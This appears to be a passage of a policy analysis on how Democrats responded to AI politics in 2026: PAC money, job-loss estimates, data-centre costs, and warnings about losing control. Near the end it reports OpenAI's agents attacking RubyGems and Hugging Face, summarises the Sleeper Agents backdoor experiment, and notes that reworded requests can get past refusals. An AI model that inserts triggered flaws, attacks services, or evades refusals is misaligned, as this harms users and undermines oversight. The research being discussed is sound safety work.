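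A super PAC can raise its win rate by giving small sums to near-certain winners, so a high win rate is not good evidence for either side. White (2026) describes these groups doing this in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*. For example, a PAC that gives $50,000 each to 40 candidates who win safe seats and $3 million each to three who lose close races can advertise a 93 percent win rate, even though 82 percent of its money went to losers. White's later article, *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (2026), finds that Fairshake won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite and 10 of the 18 competitive ones.

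Public First's results are hard to credit to its spending too. The Democrats it backed won and the Republicans it backed mostly lost, which could be expected even without its money in a year when Democrats generally won. In one Florida race, it backed the Republican, who lost to Jared Moskowitz, the Democrat backed by Leading the Future. Gage makes the same point about Guardrails Alliance, which was funded by AI workers and teachers' unions and opposed candidates it saw as close to the industry. All five of its general-election targets lost, but four of them were Republicans.

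Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) found that 13 of the 15 House Republicans known to have lost by the next day had records that favoured AI's rapid growth. The article does not compare them with the Republicans who kept their seats. If 80 percent of Republicans in close races had similar records, 12 of any 15 losers would be expected to have one even if the records had no effect on the results.

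The polls allow both readings. In an NBC exit poll, 56 percent of voters said that AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote. But *Was this the AI election?* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that fewer than 0.5 percent named either as their most important issue in an October poll. These results do not conflict, because a voter can consider many issues major factors but name only one as the most important. *US Midterms Favor Candidates Backing AI Regulation* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), written for the Center for AI Safety, calls AI's effect on the congressional results unclear, even though the Center had an interest in claiming victory. More voters had cited corruption and the cost of living than AI.

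### Staff donations, company tours and the Searchlight Institute

Employees of AI companies also gave directly to candidates. A donor may give a candidate only $3,500 for the primary and another $3,500 for the general election, but the campaign decides how to spend the money. Transformer's *AI safety's 'hard money' may be its secret weapon in the midterms* found 302 donations from Anthropic employees by the end of March 2026, worth more than $880,000. About 70 people made these donations, giving an average of over $12,500 each. OpenAI employees had given a little over $300,000. Bores received $186,000 from Anthropic employees, and Wiener received more than $110,000.

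These sums are tiny beside the super PACs' spending. They matter more early in a campaign, when a candidate needs to hire staff and persuade others that the campaign is serious. They also tie the candidates to one company's employees, and Bores's opponents accused him of being beholden to billionaires because of Public First's support. (Transformer's main donor is Coefficient Giving, some of whose employees gave to the same candidates.)

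Companies can reach Democratic offices without backing a campaign. Two Democratic fundraising consultants, Ashley Kennedy and Tonya Fulkerson, founded the Innovative Future Collective, a nonprofit that flies congressional aides to Google, Meta, Amazon, Palantir and other companies for briefings by their policy executives. *Democrats' Fundraisers Are Also Running AI's Congressional Access Operation* (Shaw, 2026) reports that the consultants' clients have included the Senate campaigns of Jacky Rosen and Haley Stevens. The nonprofit does not name its donors, but Google and Amazon both list it among the organisations they fund.

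The collective describes the trips as educational and says it "does not engage in advocacy". That claim is plausible because tax law defines lobbying narrowly, but it does not address the main criticism. An aide whose boss relies on Kennedy and Fulkerson to raise money may find their invitation hard to refuse, and aides who go on the tours hear the companies' account of AI at length. Shaw reports no evidence that a trip changed a bill.

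Think tank donors have caused a similar argument. Adam Jentleson's Searchlight Institute has pushed Democrats towards lighter AI regulation, according to Jacobin's *The "Moderate" Think Tank Pushing Dems to Loosen AI Rules*. The Lever, the investigative outlet that produced the article, found that Searchlight's incorporation papers list the philanthropist Simone Coxe as a director. Most of her family's fortune comes from her husband's investments in Nvidia, which sells data centre chips. Searchlight had not disclosed the connection.

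Coxe gives widely to Democrats and co-founded the news organisation CalMatters, so she may have joined the board for reasons other than protecting Nvidia. Jentleson wanted the party to move to the centre before AI was much of an issue. As with Google and New America, the connection does not prove that a donor dictated a position. But Searchlight tells Democrats which positions will lose them votes, and a candidate weighing its advice on AI would want to know that a director's wealth depends on the industry. Jentleson's own complaints about "the groups" make the omission more embarrassing.

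### Whether the money silenced Democrats

A super PAC can influence a party without winning many races. Fairshake spent heavily to defeat Sherrod Brown of Ohio in 2024, and other senators could see that they might lose their seats if they opposed the crypto industry. Leicht thinks AI money had this effect in 2026. It made AI the issue in every race where it was spent, he writes, so congressional leaders encouraged members to take no position, and some candidates refused to discuss AI policy at all. He names none of them, which weakens his account, though politicians who avoid a subject out of fear rarely say so.

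By the autumn, most Democrats had stopped showing any fear they had of industry spending. *A generative election* (Merchant, 2026) cites a count of more than 130 federal and gubernatorial races in which Democrats ran advertisements against technology companies or data centres. According to Hashim and colleagues, the party's House campaign committee brought up AI and data centres in almost half of the key battleground races. In South Carolina, Andrews used her opponent's industry money against her. Brown returned to the Senate although the crypto industry spent $64 million to stop him.

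But the advertisements were mostly about data centres, tax breaks and corruption. A candidate can attack all of these without saying whether developers should face outside audits or whether Congress should override state law. Newsweek rated every member of Congress on five AI subjects and found the parties far apart on data centres but close, on average, on safety, jobs, regulation and national security. Super PAC money could therefore have made AI a more prominent campaign issue while discouraging Democrats from taking positions on the questions the two networks were fighting about. It may also have done neither, because voters were already turning against data centres and Democrats would have noticed that without Leading the Future's involvement.

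Bores believes the spending helped his cause. It "really served to elevate the issue of AI", he told The Intercept, as Bot Mutiny reports. He has an obvious reason to think so, but the attacks did make him, a state legislator, nationally known and brought him millions of dollars in support from the other side.

Bores's defeat cannot show whether the spending worked. Nobody knows how he would have done if neither network had taken part, and with both spending heavily, their effects may have cancelled out. He was also running in a safe Democratic district against a favourite who supported AI safety too. Even if the effect on the Manhattan race were clear, it would not show whether the spending deterred politicians outside that race. For example, a state senator in Ohio who had planned an AI bill might have noticed the $8 million against Bores and dropped the bill, or noticed the $15 million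 for him and gone ahead.

Researchers could get better evidence by comparing how often state legislators introduced AI bills before and after the super PACs appeared, in states where the PACs were active and in states where they were not. After the next vote on preemption, they could also compare Democrats who had Leading the Future's support with those who did not. But the network chose candidates it expected to agree with, so a difference between the two groups would not show that its money had changed anyone's vote.

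## Job losses and data centres: claims carried by unions and local opposition

Unions were fighting over automation long before chatbots existed, and residents were filling zoning meetings about data centres before most Democrats in Congress had a view on them. Claims about job losses and data centres therefore reached the party by a different route from the 10^26 threshold, which began in a white paper that few voters had heard of. Researchers studied both subjects, but politicians took positions before the researchers agreed.

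### Exposed tasks and lost jobs

Most large estimates of AI's effect on work start with tasks. In a 2024 article in *Science*, Tyna Eloundou of OpenAI and three colleagues counted a task as "exposed" if AI could at least halve the time it takes without lowering quality. They found that 46 percent of jobs could eventually have more than half of their tasks exposed to language models. They did not try to distinguish between AI that helps a worker and AI that replaces one.

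Suppose a firm employs four bookkeepers for 40 hours a week each, and AI halves the time they need for tasks that fill half their week. Each saves 10 hours, so together they save 40, which is one person's working week. Half of their work is exposed to AI whether the firm dismisses one of them or takes on more clients and keeps all four.

Studies of actual employment produced conflicting results in 2025. Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen of Stanford used payroll records and found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13 percent relative to less exposed ones since late 2022. Older workers in the same occupations had no such decline. But Yale's Budget Lab found no discernible disruption in the labour market as a whole, and Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard, who matched surveys of 25,000 Danish workers to government records,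 found that chatbots had almost no effect on pay or hours.

These results could all be right, since young people in a few occupations are too small a group to move national totals. Overhiring by technology companies during the pandemic and higher interest rates could also explain the Stanford result. The Stanford study controlled for shocks to individual firms, which answers part of this objection. All three studies used data from before the autumn of 2025, so they cannot show how later models have affected jobs.

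The forecast that politicians quoted most came from Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic. In May 2025 he told Axios that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level office jobs and raise unemployment from about 4 percent to between 10 and 20 percent within one to five years. This was his personal judgement, not the result of a study. He knew more than most economists about what the next models could do, but how fast employers cut staff depends on other factors too. He also had a commercial interest in people believing that his product could do the work.

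### How Senate staff reached 97 million jobs

In October 2025 Bernie Sanders, the independent senator from Vermont who sits with the Democrats, released a report by his staff on the Health, Education, Labor and Pensions (HELP) Committee. Senate HELP Committee Minority Staff's *The Big Tech Oligarchs’ War Against Workers* (2025) gives a headline figure of nearly 100 million US jobs that AI and automation could replace in ten years. The staff calculated it in five steps:

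1. They took a federal database of occupations and found detailed task lists for 774 of them, with 15,638 tasks in all.
2. They asked GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, to rate each task. It could choose between no automation, automation with a person involved, partial automation and full automation within ten years, by any kind of AI or machine.
3. They averaged the ratings for each occupation, counting core tasks twice as heavily as supplemental ones.
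4. They converted each average into a percentage of workers displaced.
5. They multiplied that percentage by the number of people in the occupation in 2023 and added up the results, which came to 97 million.

That is nearly two-thirds of the jobs in the federal employment survey, including 89 percent of jobs for fast food and counter workers, 47 percent for truck drivers and 40 percent for registered nurses.

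The fourth step converts exposure scores into job losses. Suppose an occupation employs 100,000 people and its average score is 60 percent. Counting 60,000 lost jobs assumes that employers can combine the remaining work into 40,000 full-time jobs. But nurses, for example, would still have to be on the ward even if their paperwork disappeared. The count also assumes that lower costs bring in no extra customers.

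Economists who study automation also object to assuming that employers will pay for whatever a machine could do. Daron Acemoglu, whose research on automation and wages Sanders's staff cited, had estimated in 2024 that AI could profitably take over only about 5 percent of tasks within ten years. His estimate relied on early evidence about costs and may prove far too low, but it differs from the staff's figure mainly because the staff did not consider whether automation would be profitable. The ratings in the second step are also a chatbot's predictions, with no record of past accuracy to judge them by.

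The staff acknowledged some of this. They wrote that "no one knows exactly what will happen" and said the figure represented one potential future in which corporations push hard to replace workers. They also responded to the usual argument that new jobs will appear by saying that AI might take those jobs too. This is a reasonable worry about very capable systems, but it doesn't fix the problems with the figure.

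The number was repeated more widely than its caveats. According to the report's findings, AI "could replace" the jobs, but the subtitle uses "could destroy" and the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders Releases Report on Big Tech Oligarchs' War Against Workers* uses "could eliminate". The Hill's *Almost 100M jobs could be lost to AI, automation* called it a "Senate report" in the headline, though the article's first lines attribute it to Democratic staff. However, both that article and Axios' *AI could erase 100 million U.S. jobs, Senate Dem report finds* (2025) told readers that the number came from ChatGPT.

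Most of the report's other evidence came from companies, and some of it also lost its context. The summary quotes UnitedHealth Group, the health insurer, as expecting that "AI will direct over half of our calls" in 2025. The full sentence, in a later table, adds "to the best resource", so the company was describing how it routes calls, not who answers them. The table also lists layoffs beside statements about AI without showing that one caused the other. UPS, for example, was cutting 20,000 jobs partly because it had decided to deliver fewer parcels for Amazon.

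### What unions won, and the bills that followed

Unions had already won protections through bargaining, without any forecast of job losses. Senate HELP Committee Minority Staff list several of these agreements, including contracts that limit automation for dockworkers on both coasts and rules on the use of performers' work to train AI. In 2023, video game testers at ZeniMax, a Microsoft subsidiary, reached a tentative agreement committing the company to use AI in ways that help workers without harming them. Such contracts cover only the members of one union, and about 9 percent of US workers belonged to a union in 2024.

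Most of the report's proposals predated the concern about AI. Sanders had introduced a bill for a 32-hour week in 2024, and Democrats had been trying since 2019 to pass the Protecting the Right to Organize Act, which would make it easier to form a union. The report also called for paid leave, guaranteed pensions and a ban on companies buying back their own shares. AI gave the labour movement a new argument for its existing programme, as the climate report had for the Green New Deal. Only a few proposals were specific to automation, such as a "robot tax" on large corporations and a duty to disclose when automation causes a layoff.

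The disclosure idea also appeared the following month in the AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act, a bill from the Democrat Mark Warner and the Republican Josh Hawley. It would make large companies and federal agencies report AI-related layoffs to the Labor Department. The staff report probably did not inspire the bill, since New York had added a question about automation to its layoff notices that March. The bill would provide better evidence than a chatbot's ratings, though it would not save any jobs. Employers might still blame AI for cuts they wanted to make anyway, or avoid mentioning it.

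The next bill to take up the jobs claim was about data centres.

### Electricity prices and water

A data centre can raise other people's electricity bills in two ways. If power plants are scarce, extra demand pushes up the price of electricity for everyone on the grid. If a utility builds new lines and substations for the data centre, regulators may let the utility recover the cost from all its customers.

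The best evidence for the first effect comes from PJM, which runs the grid in all or part of 13 states, including New Jersey, Virginia, Pennsylvania, Ohio and Illinois. PJM uses auctions to pay power plants to be available when demand peaks. Its independent monitor attributed $9.3 billion of the cost of one year's auction to existing and expected data centres. Households and businesses pay these costs through their bills.

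Nationally, however, researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and the consultancy Brattle found that states where demand grew faster between 2019 and 2024 tended to have smaller price increases, because utilities could spread the fixed costs of the grid over more sales. Both findings can be true if meeting new demand is cheap while a grid has spare capacity but expensive once that capacity runs out. The national study is therefore weak evidence about prices in a region that has already run short.

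Campaigners often used a much larger number. International Business Times UK's *Bernie Sanders, AOC Push for Pausing Data Centres to Regulate AI Progress* mentions an analysis in which power costs rose by 267 percent over five years in some regions with many data centres. That figure matches the largest increase in a Bloomberg analysis of wholesale prices. Wholesale power is only part of a household's bill. If it accounts for $60 of a $150 monthly bill and its price rises by 30 percent, the bill goes up by $18, or 12 percent.

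The claim about water use is strongest locally. The Berkeley laboratory estimated that US data centres directly consumed about 17 billion gallons in 2023, while public water systems supply roughly 39 billion gallons a day. Generating the data centres' electricity consumed about twelve times as much water as the buildings did. A large site could still strain the supply in a dry county if it needs a big share of the water, but these totals give no reason to expect shortages in a wet one.

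### One moratorium bill, two justifications

On 25 March 2026 Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez announced the AI Data Center Moratorium Act, which would stop the construction and upgrading of AI data centres until Congress passed comprehensive AI legislation. That legislation would have to end the moratorium explicitly, according to the bill text quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Bernie Sanders and AOC announce bill placing moratorium on AI data centers*. Congress had failed for years to pass such a law, so the moratorium could have lasted indefinitely.

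The bill's supporters gave different reasons for it. *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office, describes it as "a reasonable pause to the development of AI to ensure the safety of humanity". The same day, the environmental group Food & Water Watch cited rising energy bills in *Sanders/AOC AI Data Center Act is Desperately Needed as Energy Bills Skyrocket* (2026). *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), from Rep. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez's office, lists conditions for lifting the pause that combine these reasons with the jobs claim. AI would have to be safe, its economic gains would have to benefit workers, and it could not raise utility prices or damage the environment.

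This made room for many groups, as the campaign against preemption had done, but stopping construction addresses some of their claims better than others. It would directly prevent new demand on the grid, but it would do less about dangerous models or layoffs, because companies could keep training and selling AI with their existing data centres. *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act Section by Section* (2026) cites Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, as a supporter of a pause, but he would support one only if other countries and companies paused too. The bill could not force them to pause, though it would ban exports of AI computing hardware to countries without similar safeguards.

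Unions had reasons both to support and to oppose data centres, because construction workers build them while the systems inside may replace office workers. One of the bill's cosponsors acknowledged this conflict in *Carson Introduces Data Center Moratorium Bill* (Office of Rep. André Carson, 2026), saying that data centres could bring good union jobs but also wipe out other jobs.

Ocasio-Cortez introduced the House version in June with nine cosponsors, while her 2019 Green New Deal resolution had 102 sponsors. If a party's position is what most of its officials commit to, the moratorium was the position of a faction.

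### How local opposition changed politicians' positions

The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to local data centers rises sharply* (2026) reports that 61 percent of adults opposed new data centres in their area in a June–July survey, up from 49 percent in a survey that ended in March. But the share who thought the government had done too little to regulate AI stayed at 68 percent over the same period.

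A Fox News poll found that 70 percent of voters opposed an AI data centre in their community, according to *2028 Dems dodge on Bernie's push to pause AI development* (Otterbein and Thompson, 2026). Some of those voters may accept a data centre in another county, so the figure does not show the same support for a national ban.

Two Democratic governors, both possible presidential candidates, reversed course on data centres. Josh Shapiro of Pennsylvania had celebrated a $20 billion Amazon investment in them in June 2025, but by August 2026 his administration was attacking "irresponsible" ones. J.B. Pritzker of Illinois, who had signed tax breaks for data centres in 2019, revoked them. Otterbein and Thompson found the rest of the field cautious. When they asked nearly 20 potential Democratic contenders about a data-centre moratorium and Sanders's separate call to halt AI development, roughly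 half did not reply. Only Ocasio-Cortez and Ro Khanna had expressed any support for a pause on data centres.

Senator Raphael Warnock of Georgia went further than most. In August he visited the proposed site of an OpenAI data centre, met residents worried about bills and pollution, and called for a statewide moratorium, according to Newsweek's *Who are Josh Hawley's allies in national data center moratorium?* (2026). He would exempt projects that did not raise water or electricity bills, cause pollution or involve secret deals. Constituents appear to have changed his mind, though his office announced the visit and the new position together, so he may have decided before he arrived.

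The demand for an end to secret deals is better evidence of local influence. Developers often ask local officials to sign nondisclosure agreements, so residents may learn about a project only when it is nearly settled. Their complaint had little to do with research on AI, and it reached Congress through Representative Greg Landsman, an Ohio Democrat. Evans reports in *Ohio congressman introduces bill requiring data centers to pay their own way* that Landsman's No Harm Data Centers Act would make data centres pay for the new energy infrastructure they need, bar elected officials from signing nondisclosure agreements, and require the government to study environmental effects. Ohio legislators were pursuing nearly identical changes, but Landsman doubted that the state would act.

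Landsman then introduced parts of the package separately. His office's *Landsman Introduced Third AI Data Center Bill in Congress* (2026) describes a July bill under which the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine would study noise, pollution and water use. He asked for this research after proposing the regulation, although research is supposed to come first. In September he and Jamie Raskin, a Democrat, joined Tom Barrett, a Michigan Republican, on a bill to make companies negotiate data-centre plans in public.

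### Weaker evidence, faster adoption

The speed at which each claim spread did not match the strength of its evidence. Amodei's forecast and the 97 million figure gave Democrats a dramatic danger to cite in 2025, but measured job losses were confined to a small group of workers, and the party had not agreed on a remedy. Data-centre costs were better documented, at least in PJM's region, and politicians acted on them within months. But governors and senators also acted on concerns about water and noise, where the evidence varied from site to site, and the moratorium went well beyond what the research on prices justified.

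The availability of a remedy explains the difference between the two issues better than the quality of the research does. State regulators already decide who pays for power lines, and a county can refuse a building permit, but no agency is responsible for stopping employers from replacing people with software. Voters can also see a data centre and read an electricity bill, while someone who never gets an interview cannot tell whether AI was the reason. This fits Kingdon's theory that a problem needs a proposal that is ready to use. It also fits the view that politicians follow voters, because the polls shifted before Democrats made most of their commitments.

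### Republicans and the data-centre pause

Political scientists say a party "owns" an issue when voters have a settled belief that it handles the issue better. Democrats did not own the issue of data centres in 2026. Mike Rogers, the Republican Senate candidate in Michigan, backed a one-year moratorium on new data centres, and Stacy Garrity, the Republican candidate for governor of Pennsylvania, wanted a pause. Senator Roger Marshall of Kansas, also a Republican, said he would support local moratoriums. Hawley had joined the Democrat Richard Blumenthal in February on a bill to make data centres supply their own power, and after the midterms he urged Republicans to pass a moratorium before they lost the Senate.

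Adam Carlson, a progressive pollster, told Otterbein and Thompson that the Democrats' caution was "a big strategic error" and that Vice President JD Vance could get ahead of them by endorsing a moratorium. That was possible, but Vance would have had to break with an administration that was promoting data centres.

The parties also competed over who should get credit for lower bills. Senator Jon Husted, an Ohio Republican, proposed a Ratepayer Protection Act to make technology companies pay for the power and infrastructure they use, and President Trump said he would sign it. Democrats called it toothless, according to National Journal's *Dems say Husted's data-center bill is toothless. Will it matter?* (2026), and Husted blamed them when the Senate blocked it in September. The Democrats may well have been right about the bill, but they also had a reason to deny Husted a success, because he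 was up for election that November against the Democrat Sherrod Brown.

After the election, supporters of the moratorium held a press conference outside the Capitol, hosted by Food & Water Watch. Times Republican's *Some US House Dems urge a national moratorium* (2026) lists Jim McGovern, Chellie Pingree and two newly elected members among the attendees. McGovern is the senior Democrat on the Rules Committee, which controls how bills reach the House floor, so the moratorium has a better chance of a vote in 2027 than in 2026. A vote would force a couple of hundred Democrats who have criticised data centres to say whether they want construction to stop.

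## Warnings of lost control and the Democratic response in autumn 2026

In August 2026, hardly any of the Democrats who might run for president would say whether companies should stop building AI that people might be unable to control. In September, several of them called for inspectors in AI companies, independent oversight or an international treaty. In the weeks between, a researcher left Anthropic with a public warning, the press reported another attack by OpenAI's agents, and the heads of leading AI companies asked for more government oversight.

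### Democrats before September

Democrats were already taking up AI before September 2026, but mostly because of risks other than loss of control. Axios' *Inside Democrats' emerging AI playbook* (2025) describes a party message about inequality and harm to workers, and notes that Democrats had done little to regulate AI when they controlled Congress. By May 2026 Bernie Sanders was proposing a data-centre moratorium, protection for displaced workers and cooperation with China on AI safety, according to Axios (2026). PYMNTS's *Democrats Roll Out Wave of AI Bills as Voter Concerns Mount* (2026) reported in June that more Democrats were introducing AI bills because voters worried about the effects on their communities.

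In August Sanders called on the heads of AI companies to "stop building machines that humans cannot control." Otterbein and Thompson asked nearly 20 possible presidential candidates whether they agreed. Only one answered directly, and none endorsed the call. Kamala Harris, Gavin Newsom and Pete Buttigieg did not reply. Rahm Emanuel, a former mayor of Chicago, came closest to criticising Sanders, asking, "A pause is fine — but then what?" He then turned to energy, calling for faster permits and for technology companies to pay for grid upgrades.

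### The September warnings

Jacob Coxon, the researcher who resigned from Anthropic, said that AI "could kill us by the end of the decade." Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment research, agreed that the danger was real and put the chance of human extinction above 10 percent. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81* (2026) adds that this was his personal estimate for the next decade and that he considered current models low-risk.

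*Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI* (Wimbish and Dayen, 2026) lists four developments that followed within days. The New York Times reported that Anthropic had stopped several efforts by scientists whose research could have produced biological weapons. The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's agents had attacked RubyGems, a service for sharing software, two months before they attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI's Sam Altman said the company would not go public that year, "given everything happening with safety", and Anthropic's Dario Amodei published an essay arguing that the industry should slow down.

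President Trump called the warnings a "HOAX" and said he was the only control AI needed. *Potential Democratic candidates race to respond to AI threat amid Trump's dismissals* (Colvin, 2026) describes how Democrats responded quickly. At a rally on the weekend of 12–13 September, Senator Jon Ossoff of Georgia said a capable president would "rush inspectors into frontier labs", demand legislation and lead the world towards an AI treaty. Senator Ruben Gallego of Arizona called AI "a true existential threat" and asked Republican leaders to set up a select committee.

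Abdul El-Sayed, the Democratic Senate candidate in Michigan, went furthest. He wanted to halt frontier research, create a regulatory agency and turn AI companies into public benefit corporations, whose directors must consider the public interest as well as profit. The last demand would have changed little at Anthropic and OpenAI's commercial arm, which were already public benefit corporations. El-Sayed's Republican opponent, Mike Rogers, also called for a slowdown two days after Amodei's essay appeared.

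### How far the candidates moved

Four possible candidates can be compared directly, because Otterbein and Thompson recorded where they stood in August.

| Politician | August | September to November |
|---|---|---|
| Gavin Newsom | No reply | Signed an order on outside verification and a shutdown switch |
| Josh Shapiro | His administration criticised "irresponsible" data centres | Called for federal rules requiring independent oversight of AI companies |
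| Mark Kelly | Opposed data centres in communities that do not want them | Promised a bill for an industry-financed fund for workers; later demanded "independent examiners" in AI companies |
| Chris Van Hollen | Supported a bill to make data centres pay their own energy costs | Said "Inaction is not an option" on the risk of losing control |

The change is smaller than it looks, because the August question was about halting AI development and none of the four called for a halt afterwards. A senator who declined to endorse a pause in August could already have favoured outside oversight. Only asking all the candidates the same question again would show whether they had changed their minds. But the politicians could choose what to emphasise on both occasions, and loss of control had clearly become a subject they wanted to discuss publicly.

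Candidates in local races were slower to take up the warnings of lost control. At a September rally in a competitive New York House district, Colvin found, the crowd cheered when the Democrat Cait Conley promised to ban data centres, but nobody directly mentioned the wider risks of AI. Some Democrats feared the kind of super PAC spending that Alex Bores had faced. Common Dreams' *'F\*ck the Consultants'* (2026) quotes a complaint that candidates feared attack advertisements from AI billionaires and so were avoiding a subject on which voters of both parties agreed. Conley may also have talked about data centres because her audience cared about them. Bores thought voters were directing all their worries about AI at data centres because local decisions about them were "the first time that AI is meeting democracy."

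A second round of statements followed in late November, after Axios reported that employees at OpenAI and Anthropic increasingly feared their most powerful models could not be released safely. *The flashing red lights couldn't be brighter* (Mills, 2026) quotes Senator Brian Schatz of Hawaii as saying it was "absolutely indefensible" to put off action until next year. Sanders again demanded a pause. Wes Moore, another possible candidate, set out a plan for regulation, and as governor of Maryland he can, unlike the senators, propose a state law and sign it. He said voters hated AI because they feared losing control.

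### Incidents, insiders and papers

None of the Democrats whom Colvin and Mills quote mentioned a study. Kelly said that "the people inside AI companies are sounding the alarm", and Sanders referred to the fears of "the humans who are creating AI".

The attacks by AI agents had not been enough to change the debate. Axios had covered the Hugging Face break-in by 6 August, more than two weeks before it published its survey, yet almost every candidate still avoided the survey's question about halting development. Coxon's resignation, Hubinger's estimate, the second reported attack, Amodei's essay and Trump's reply all came in September, less than two months before an election. The order of events suggests that insiders' warnings mattered more than the first attack, but nobody can separate their effect from that of Trump's remarks, which gave Democrats an easy way to contrast themselves with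 him.

The attacks are good evidence that AI agents can do serious things their developers did not intend. Outsiders can check the records of a break-in, and the victims have no reason to exaggerate how capable OpenAI's products are. But a break-in does not show that people could not stop a more capable system, or that such a system would kill anyone.

Hubinger's 10 percent estimate is harder to assess because there are no past extinctions from AI to compare it with, whereas an insurer can check a flood estimate against past floods. Two equally well-informed researchers could look at the same experiments and say 1 percent and 50 percent. Hubinger's estimate does show that a senior researcher with access to unreleased work took the danger seriously, which is a reason for legislators to investigate it.

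Axios's November report relied on more than two dozen sources familiar with the companies' internal debates, which is a lot for a news story. But the two companies employ thousands of people, so reporters looking for worried employees will probably find some. Mills reports that some sources thought researchers could fix the problem, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models.

Research still influenced the debate indirectly, because several of the insiders were researchers. Hubinger was the lead author of *Sleeper Agents* (2024), for which researchers trained language models to write secure code when told that the year was 2023 but insert security flaws when told it was 2024. Standard safety training did not reliably remove this hidden behavior. The experiment showed that a company might fail to remove deception if it arose, but not that models become deceptive on their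 own, since the researchers had trained the behavior in deliberately.

When a senator hears that a leading safety researcher fears human extinction, such experiments have partly shaped that fear, but the senator does not hear the conditions under which they were run. This is close to the "conceptual" use of research, so the lack of citations in the senators' statements does not show that research was irrelevant.

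### The origin of the demand for inspectors

Researchers had proposed outside examination of AI companies years before Ossoff's speech. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020), by Miles Brundage and colleagues, recommended a task force on how to conduct and pay for third-party audits. The 2023 white paper *Frontier AI Regulation* proposed outside scrutiny of the most capable models.

In 2024 Stephen Casper and colleagues argued in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that auditors need more than the ability to ask a model questions. A model might refuse 1,000 requests for help with a weapon but answer another one worded differently, and an auditor who sees only the replies could easily miss this. An auditor with access to the model's internal settings could slightly retrain a copy and see whether the dangerous knowledge was still there. Company documents would also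 show which tests the developer had run and what it had found.

State legislators had already turned part of this research into bills. California's vetoed SB 1047 would have required annual audits. In *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them*, Trahan (2026) credits Illinois with the first US law to require annual independent safety audits of frontier AI companies. The proposal for outside audits therefore existed before the September warnings, as Kingdon's theory would predict.

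Stationing an inspector inside a company differs from auditing it annually, and resembles the regulation of nuclear power more than anything in these papers. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has stationed resident inspectors at US power plants since the late 1970s. Kelly compared AI with nuclear weapons when he asked for examiners. David Robinson, who resigned from OpenAI's safety team in the autumn, wrote that AI companies should run "like nuclear-power plants or busy airports" (Hashim and Irwin, 2026, *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation*).

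In December, Representative Lori Trahan proposed that independent evaluators have "embedded access" to the largest AI companies and that developers report near misses as well as actual incidents. US pilots have been able to report near misses confidentially since 1976. Researchers made the case for deep access, but the idea of placing inspectors inside companies permanently more likely came from older safety regulation. No unusual definition or number links the inspectors to one paper the way the figure of 10^26 operations links Biden's order to the 2023 white paper.

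Ossoff, Kelly and Trahan may also have had different systems in mind. "Inspectors" suggests government employees with legal powers, while Trahan's "independent evaluators" could work for private organisations. Someone will have to decide who pays them, what they may see and whether they can stop a training run. An evaluator who works inside one company for years may grow too close to it, which is why the nuclear regulator limits how long an inspector may stay at one plant.

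### Groups that want to shape the party's position

After losing his primary, Bores founded an advocacy group called Who Decides to influence how Democrats respond to AI. He told Colvin he was encouraged by a "vibe shift" among governors, who had begun to propose their own rules instead of only asking Washington to act. He had written a state law on frontier models, which he could offer governors as a draft.

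A second group, Tomorrow Together, spent $6.5 million in the midterms on behalf of candidates who wanted more AI regulation, according to ABC News' *Democratic political group launches new push to shape AI agenda* (2026). In November it announced a research programme on how to talk to voters about AI, with an initial budget of $1.1 million. This research could help a candidate explain why the country needs inspectors, but it cannot show whether they would find a dangerous model.

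The group's co-founder Rob Flaherty said that voters had not known which party to trust on AI at the start of the campaign, and that Trump had since given Democrats the lead. If so, Democrats could become the party voters trust on AI, but there is little evidence that the advantage would last. Pew Research Center surveys found Democrats more concerned about AI than Republicans in June, before Trump called the September warnings a hoax, so he cannot have created the whole difference between the parties that autumn. The Democratic data analyst David Shor also said AI regulation was a rare issue that voters in both parties support, which would make it easy for a Republican to adopt. ABC News reported that Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, had already distanced himself from Trump's position.

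Maddie Kriger, who runs Tomorrow Together's programmes, said the group wanted to be ready for "more and worse AI incidents" in the next year. A group that expects a policy window would prepare this way, but a message that tests well is only useful in a crisis if somebody has also written a workable law.

None of these groups had the influence over Democratic nominations that unions sometimes have, and the candidates had begun speaking about the issue before Tomorrow Together started its research. The Democratic response that autumn therefore looks more like what Karol calls coalition expansion, which leaders can easily reverse.

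### The objection that panic helps the companies

Some of the strongest criticism came from the left. In *The American Prospect*, a progressive magazine that has long supported the antitrust movement, Wimbish and Dayen argued that Coxon's warning had caused "mass panic" and that this was the worst setting for making policy. They suspected that OpenAI and Anthropic wanted a slowdown because both companies were spending so much money, and asked why Democrats did not use existing laws.

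The suspicion about money is plausible. If two companies each plan to spend $10 billion on their next model because they fear falling behind, agreeing to wait a year lets both put off the expense without losing customers to each other. Amodei had suggested that the largest companies be allowed to coordinate on slowing down. Wimbish and Dayen considered this the beginning of a cartel, and such coordination would have much the same effect on competition even if the companies' fears were sincere.

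But a financial motive does not explain the insiders' behaviour well. Coxon gave up a job at a leading AI company. Hashim and Irwin report that OpenAI fired three employees in October, one of whom believed it was for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests. A company that wanted to spread alarm would have little reason to fire someone for that, although the public has heard mainly the employee's account. The danger could also be real even if executives profit from talking about it.

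The argument for using existing law is stronger where harm has already occurred. California's attorney general was able to sue OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack without a new AI law, but the suit came about four months after the attack. Damages paid months later may be enough when a dataset is stolen, but they would be a poor remedy for a pandemic.

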